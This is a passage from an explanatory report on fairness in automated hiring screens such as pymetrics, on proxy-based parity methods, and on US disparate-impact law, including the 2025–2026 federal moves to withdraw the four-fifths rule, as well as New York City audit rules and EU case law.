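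A formal audit also missed the problem. A New York City law requires yearly bias audits. For this purpose, BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023) reviewed pooled figures from all the models pymetrics used in 2022 for employers with a presence in the city. The impact ratio was 0.915 for black applicants and 0.917 for Asian applicants, and the overall verdict was "PASS".

### Parity without looking at the group

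An employer who found such a gap could close it with a separate cut-off for each race, but the 1991 ban on adjusting test scores rules that out in the United States. It would also be impractical for pymetrics, which doesn't know most applicants' race. Developers therefore often use group membership to build or test a model, then leave it out when the model scores applicants.

Lipton, McAuley and Chouldechova (2018) showed that training a model for parity in this way can change how it ranks people within each group. The model can give weight to features that correlate with group membership, even if they don't matter for the job. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) repeats their example of hair length.

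For example, the employer from the previous section has 60 interviews to divide among 100 men, who average 70 points on its test, and 100 women, who average 60. Suppose 80 of the women and 20 of the men have long hair, and hair length is unrelated to scores within each sex. The employer can interview 30 men and 30 women without asking anyone's sex by adding 15.4 points for long hair and setting the cut-off at 78.8.

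| | One cut-off | Separate cut-offs by sex | Bonus for long hair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews for 80 women with long hair | 11 | 24 | 29 |
| Interviews for 20 women with short hair | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Interviews for 20 men with long hair | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Interviews for 80 men with short hair | 37 | 24 | 15 |
| Average test score of those interviewed | 78.0 | 76.6 | 74.9 |

Both methods in the last two columns achieve exact parity. Separate cut-offs keep the order of candidates within each sex, but the hair bonus doesn't. Under the bonus, a long-haired woman with 64 points gets an interview and a short-haired woman with 75 doesn't. The short-haired woman would have got an interview if the employer had not tried to help women. The bonus also gives the employer weaker candidates on average.

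Lipton and colleagues concluded that treating groups differently openly is better than doing it through proxies. If the test score is the similarity metric, both methods violate individual fairness. Separate cut-offs treat people with the same score differently only if they are of different sexes, while the bonus also does this to some people of the same sex. Yet the bonus passes the imaginary twin test, because a man and a woman with the same score and the same hair get the same decision.

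Real proxies would seem more relevant to the decision than hair. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* describes an admissions model that reaches parity by favouring applicants in human-computer interaction, a field that more women have chosen, over applicants in machine learning. The rule is meant to help women, but it disadvantages women who work on machine learning and gives future applicants a reason to stay in fields where women are already common.

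Reordering can happen even with a single test score and no proxy. Cole and Williamson (2019), in *Avoiding Resentment Via Monotonic Fairness*, simulated a majority whose scores were more spread out than the minority's, so most of the very high scorers came from the majority. With no fairness rule, the majority's odds of acceptance were 2.58 times the minority's. A penalty for disparity cut this ratio to 1.13 by giving everyone who scored between 0.9 and 4.0 a lower chance of acceptance than people who scored exactly 0.9, so the higher scorers would have improved their chances by answering some questions wrongly.

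Cole and Williamson fix this by requiring that a better score never lowers anyone's chance, and even with that requirement the ratio fell to 1.11. Their rule would not prevent the hair bonus, because it compares people who differ in one respect where more is clearly better, and among people with the same hair length, a higher score is still always favoured. The rule would help even less with the pymetrics games, where nobody can say that taking more risks with a balloon is better.

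### Whether deployed screens reorder people

pymetrics does not use a parity penalty, but its search for features with small group differences could have a similar effect. Suppose that quick reactions matter for a job and that one group has quicker reactions on average. A model that drops reaction speed to narrow the gap can no longer tell quick people from slow people within either group, and features that matter less will decide their order.

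Nobody seems to have measured this in a hiring screen that employers actually use. Lipton and colleagues ran their experiments on existing data sets. Wilson and colleagues compared alternative models by impact ratio and predictive performance, but not by which applicants moved up or down. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how good the applicants were and could not see what other models pymetrics might have built.

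Their data do show that a screen can repeat its judgement of a person across applications. pymetrics reuses an applicant's results for 330 days, and 42 of its models served more than one employer. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4 per cent got no recommendation from any of them, which is more than independent decisions would produce. In an earlier experiment, where other researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, the rate of total rejection was about what independent decisions would produce. Judging the same person in the same way every time is consistent with individual fairness. But if a model lowers someone's score for an irrelevant habit in how they play the games, similar models are likely to do the same at the next employer.

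A vendor could measure the reordering fairly easily by training two models on the same employees, one with the search for small group differences and one without. It could then score the same applicants with both models and compare the order within each race. Rescoring applicants takes little work. For a simulation, Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run 495 models on 939 past applicants. Finding out whether the new order is worse would be harder, because it would take the kind of random trial of applicants described in the previous section.

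*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes software that would run beside an employer's applicant tracking system and explain decisions one at a time, because toolkits such as AIF360 work mainly on groups. An audit of single decisions could expose a bonus for long hair, since changing only an applicant's hair would change the result. Auditing the 64 game features in the code that Wilson and colleagues examined would be harder, because an auditor would first have to know which are irrelevant to the job.

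## The four-fifths rule in law since 1971

pymetrics tested its models against a ratio of 0.8 because four federal agencies had put that figure in their guidelines in 1978. The guidelines interpret a line of law that began with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), and the EEOC is now trying to withdraw them.

### From Duke Power to the guidelines

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate against anyone "because of" race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Read literally, the text covers only disparate treatment. Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required workers to have a high school education or pass a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded more black workers than white ones, and neither was closely related to job performance.

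The lower courts had found that Duke Power did not intend to discriminate, despite evidence to the contrary. According to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion hostile to this area of law, the company's jobs were rigidly segregated, and it had imposed a new written test on the day Title VII took effect. The Supreme Court ruled for the workers without relying on intent, holding that good intentions do not excuse requirements that act as "built-in headwinds" for a group. Employers could still keep any requirement related to job performance.

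*Griggs* didn't settle how large a difference must be before an employer has to justify it. In 1978 the EEOC, the Labor and Justice Departments and the Civil Service Commission addressed this question by including the four-fifths rule in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The guidelines require employers to validate only those procedures that have an adverse impact.

### What a worker and an employer must each prove

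In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery pointed out that most cannery workers were nonwhite and most noncannery workers were white. The Supreme Court held that the workers also had to identify the particular practice that caused the difference. The Court also made it easier for employers to defend a practice. In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress reversed the change that helped employers but kept the requirement to identify a particular practice.

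A case now has three steps:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

The four-fifths rule applies only to the first step. Suppose the bank with 80 loans were an employer that had 80 jobs to fill and could tell exactly who would do them well. Its impact ratio of 0.6 would fail the rule, but it would still win the case, because its method selects only good workers and every alternative with a higher ratio would select fewer good workers. Title VII also states that it doesn't require preferential treatment of any group to correct an imbalance in the workforce.

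At the second step, the guidelines accept three kinds of evidence. An employer can show that scores predict performance, as the National Academies committee tried to do for the federal aptitude test. It can show that the test samples the work itself, as a typing test does for typists. Or it can show that the test measures a trait the job requires.

### Why the ratio and a significance test disagree

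The impact ratio measures the size of a difference, while a significance test measures how easily chance could have produced it. The table uses the $z$ statistic from the pymetrics study, where 1.96 or more counts as significant.

| Men hired | Women hired | Impact ratio | $z$ | Below four-fifths? | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 0.70 | 0.96 | Yes | No |
| 50 of 100 | 35 of 100 | 0.70 | 2.15 | Yes | Yes |
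| 500 of 1,000 | 450 of 1,000 | 0.90 | 2.24 | No | Yes |
| 990 of 1,000 | 950 of 1,000 | 0.96 | 5.24 | No | Yes |

The first two employers hire at the same rates, but only the second has enough applicants to rule out chance with any confidence. The last employer easily passes the four-fifths rule even though it rejects women five times as often as men. When an employer hires nearly everyone, the ratio of selection rates stays close to one even if rejection rates differ greatly.

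For small employers, the rule produces many false alarms. Suppose an employer decides whether to hire each of 20 men and 20 women by tossing a fair coin. The lower selection rate will be less than four-fifths of the higher one about 46 per cent of the time. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, this would almost never happen. Agencies can disregard such results, but an employer who looks only at the ratio may change a neutral procedure because of a difference that arose by chance.

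### The argument about quotas

In *Wards Cove*, the Supreme Court itself worried that if workers could sue over raw statistics, many employers' only practical option would be to set racial quotas for their workforces. In 2009 Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in the New Haven firefighters' case that disparate-impact law places a "racial thumb on the scales". The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, quotes his prediction of a "war between disparate impact and equal protection", the constitutional guarantee that the government treats people equally.

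The Office of Legal Counsel took Scalia's side in June 2026, responding to a request from the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas. It argues that nearly every job requirement has an adverse impact on some group, so nearly every employer is at risk. Validation, the main defence under the guidelines, requires an employer to document 19, 25 or 34 "essential" items, depending on the kind of evidence. An employer may find it cheaper to watch its numbers and adjust its decisions until the numbers look safe. The Office calls the result a "qualified racial-proportionality mandate" and concludes that the guidelines are unconstitutional.

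Defenders reply that the law targets only differences an employer can't justify. The National Women's Law Center (2026) describes the last step as a search for a policy that meets the employer's needs without the same unjustified harm. Hiring by quota also gives an employer little legal protection, since it exposes the employer to a claim of disparate treatment, and the 1991 Act bans the most direct way of using test scores to fill a quota.

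SIOP (2025), the professional society of industrial psychologists, adds that the guidelines protect merit, because without a common standard for whether a test predicts performance, each manager can decide what "merit" means. It cites research in which well-designed, validated selection procedures raised productivity by 20 to 50 per cent. Industrial psychologists earn money from validating tests, so they have an interest in keeping the guidelines, but the argument is sound, though limited. An employer can pass the four-fifths rule with a useless test, and only validation would reveal the problem.

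The Office's argument about incentives is plausible, but the Office supports it with court cases and legal scholarship, not data on how often employers respond to the guidelines by hiring according to race. The pressure to do so also weakens once the ratio reaches 0.8. In the loan example, the bank needed six swaps to satisfy the four-fifths rule and ten to reach parity. Each of those six swaps, if made by race, would still be disparate treatment, so a threshold below parity reduces the problem but does not remove it.

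### How the Justice Department would change the test

The Office does not conclude that Title VII is unconstitutional. It proposes to keep disparate impact as a way of detecting hidden intent, and would change all three steps accordingly. From the start of a lawsuit, workers would need stronger proof that the practice caused the difference. Employers would need to show only that the practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose. The alternative would have to work just as well for the employer, and a reasonable dispute about its cost or effectiveness would defeat the claim.

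These changes are hard to reconcile with *Griggs*. The Office presumes that aptitude tests and high school graduation requirements are job-related, yet Duke Power lost over those two kinds of requirement. The Office distinguishes the case by pointing to signs that Duke Power intended to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company despite a finding that it had no such intent.

The Office has more recent support in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court limited liability under one part of the Voting Rights Act to cases where the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. Congress had amended that part to cover discriminatory results, so the wording it added to Title VII in 1991 may protect disparate-impact claims less firmly than it appears to. When the Court accepted such claims in housing in 2015, it warned that liability based only on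 a statistical disparity would raise serious constitutional questions.

In the opinion, the Office argues that even a race-neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. This could affect the methods in the earlier sections. Taken literally, it could cover a vendor that never uses race as an input but chooses among its models to narrow racial gaps, as pymetrics did. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the last step of the legal test, which makes an employer liable for refusing an equally effective practice with less impact, because an employer who looks for such a practice before anyone sues is also trying to change the racial outcome.

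### The executive order and the agencies

President Trump's Executive Order 14281, of 23 April 2025, aimed to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) reports that the order directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing any law or regulation that includes such liability. The Justice Department quotes the order's claim that this liability creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes. That claim overstates the law, since an employer can rebut the presumption by justifying its practice, but it reflects the Office's point that validation is hard.

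The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its own Title VI regulations in December 2025. Title VI covers programmes that receive federal money. Congress amended Title VII to include disparate impact but never did the same for Title VI. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, had told its examiners in July 2025 to stop looking for disparate impact in lending.

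The EEOC decided to stop investigating claims based on disparate impact, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Kalpana Kotagal, the only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, objected that employers increasingly use AI tools that can contain "inherent biases". In July 2026 the federal personnel office, OPM, removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations, but it still requires selection to be job-related. The EEOC has also voted to rescind its guidance on arrest and conviction records. The Office of Legal Counsel had criticised the agency on this subject.

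The EEOC is withdrawing the 1978 guidelines in two parts. The National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the agency planned to issue a final rule withdrawing the interpretive part in November 2026, effective January 2027, without inviting public comment. This part contains the validation standards and presumably the four-fifths rule. The other part requires employers to keep records that allow analysis by race, sex and ethnicity. The EEOC can withdraw this part only after proposing to do so and considering public comments.

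Law360 reported that a proposed rescission had gone to the White House for review by October 2026. Under the agency's timetable, the interpretive guidelines would remain in effect until January 2027, and such dates often slip.

### What remains if the guidelines go

The EEOC's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* (2026) acknowledges that under Title VII the agency can make binding rules only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting. The four-fifths rule was therefore never binding law, which makes it easier to withdraw but limits the effect of withdrawing it.

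| Part of the system | Where it comes from | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Four-fifths rule and validation standards | The 1978 guidelines | Each agency, for its own enforcement |
| Duty to keep selection records by group | EEOC regulation | The EEOC, after public comment |
| Federal investigations of disparate impact | Enforcement policy | The EEOC, which has stopped them |
| Liability, the employer's defence and the search for alternatives | Title VII, as amended in 1991 | Congress or the courts |
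| Ban on adjusting test scores by group | The 1991 Act | Congress or the courts |
| State and city rules | State and local law | Legislatures or the courts |

Workers can still sue even if the EEOC takes no action, but they must first file a charge with the agency. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes that the Office's opinion doesn't have the force of law, and predicts that future challenges to disparate-impact liability will use the opinion's arguments.

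Employers could be worse off in one respect without the guidelines, because they keep the statutory defence of business necessity but lose the government's instructions for proving it. The National Law Review says courts may still treat the validation standards as persuasive, since these draw on decades of research and Supreme Court precedent. It advises employers to keep their records.

The loss of data may matter more than the loss of the threshold. Without the threshold, anyone could still compare selection rates, but only with a count of the applicants in each group. The EEOC also wants to end the annual reports, required since 1966, in which employers with at least 100 workers count their staff by race and sex. It estimates that these take 5.2 million hours a year and cost employers $273 million. Seyfarth, another law firm, reports that the commissioners voted two to one in July 2026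 to publish the proposal. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* finds the proposal ironic because employers can use the same data to defend themselves. The reports cover people already employed, so they can't be used to calculate an impact ratio for a hiring test, but they can help identify where to look for one.

### New York City's published ratios

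Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to publish impact ratios for automated hiring tools. An employer that uses a covered tool must get an independent audit every year, post a summary and notify candidates. The summary gives ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, comparing each category with the most-selected one.

The city's audit law requires employers to publish their ratios, which the federal guidelines don't, but it sets no threshold like the one in the guidelines. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has therefore complied with the audit law, although potential plaintiffs could use that number against it. The "PASS" that BABL AI gave pymetrics was the auditor's own verdict, since the city's law doesn't award one.

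For tools that score applicants, the city's rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This comparison can miss large differences among the top scorers. Suppose two groups both average 50 points, and their scores follow bell curves with standard deviations of 10 and 5. Half of each group is above the median, so the published ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only people with more than 65 points, it interviews 6.7 per cent of the first group and 0.13 per cent of the second, a ratio of 0.02.

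### Whether adjusting for parity is lawful in Europe

European law also distinguishes direct discrimination from neutral rules that disadvantage a group, but it has no four-fifths rule. A court asks whether the neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage, and the employer can defend the rule as an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

Poe and El Mestari (2024), in *The Conflict Between Algorithmic Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, argue that adjusting a hiring system to achieve parity can itself breach European non-discrimination law. Rulings by the European Court of Justice give this argument some support. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court rejected a rule in Bremen that automatically preferred a woman to an equally qualified man wherever women were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule because officials could still choose the man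 for reasons specific to him. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that preferred an adequately qualified candidate of the under-represented sex to a better-qualified candidate of the other sex.

In the interview example, the employer used separate cut-offs and gave a place to a woman who scored 66 but not to a man who scored 74. If the test is accurate, the employer automatically prefers the less qualified candidate without considering either person's circumstances, which *Abrahamsson* suggests is unlawful.

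One reply is that guaranteeing an interview is different from guaranteeing a job. In *Badeck* (2000), the Court accepted a German scheme that guaranteed interviews to qualified women in fields where they were under-represented, because it gave them an extra opportunity and not the post itself. The other reply is that parity may correct a fault in the test. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had already argued in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (2021) that European law aims at substantive equality, so a model that preserves existing inequalities needs justification too. If the test underrates women so much that the woman with 66 is the abler candidate, the man can no longer rely on *Abrahamsson*, although the employer would need evidence that the test is faulty to that degree.
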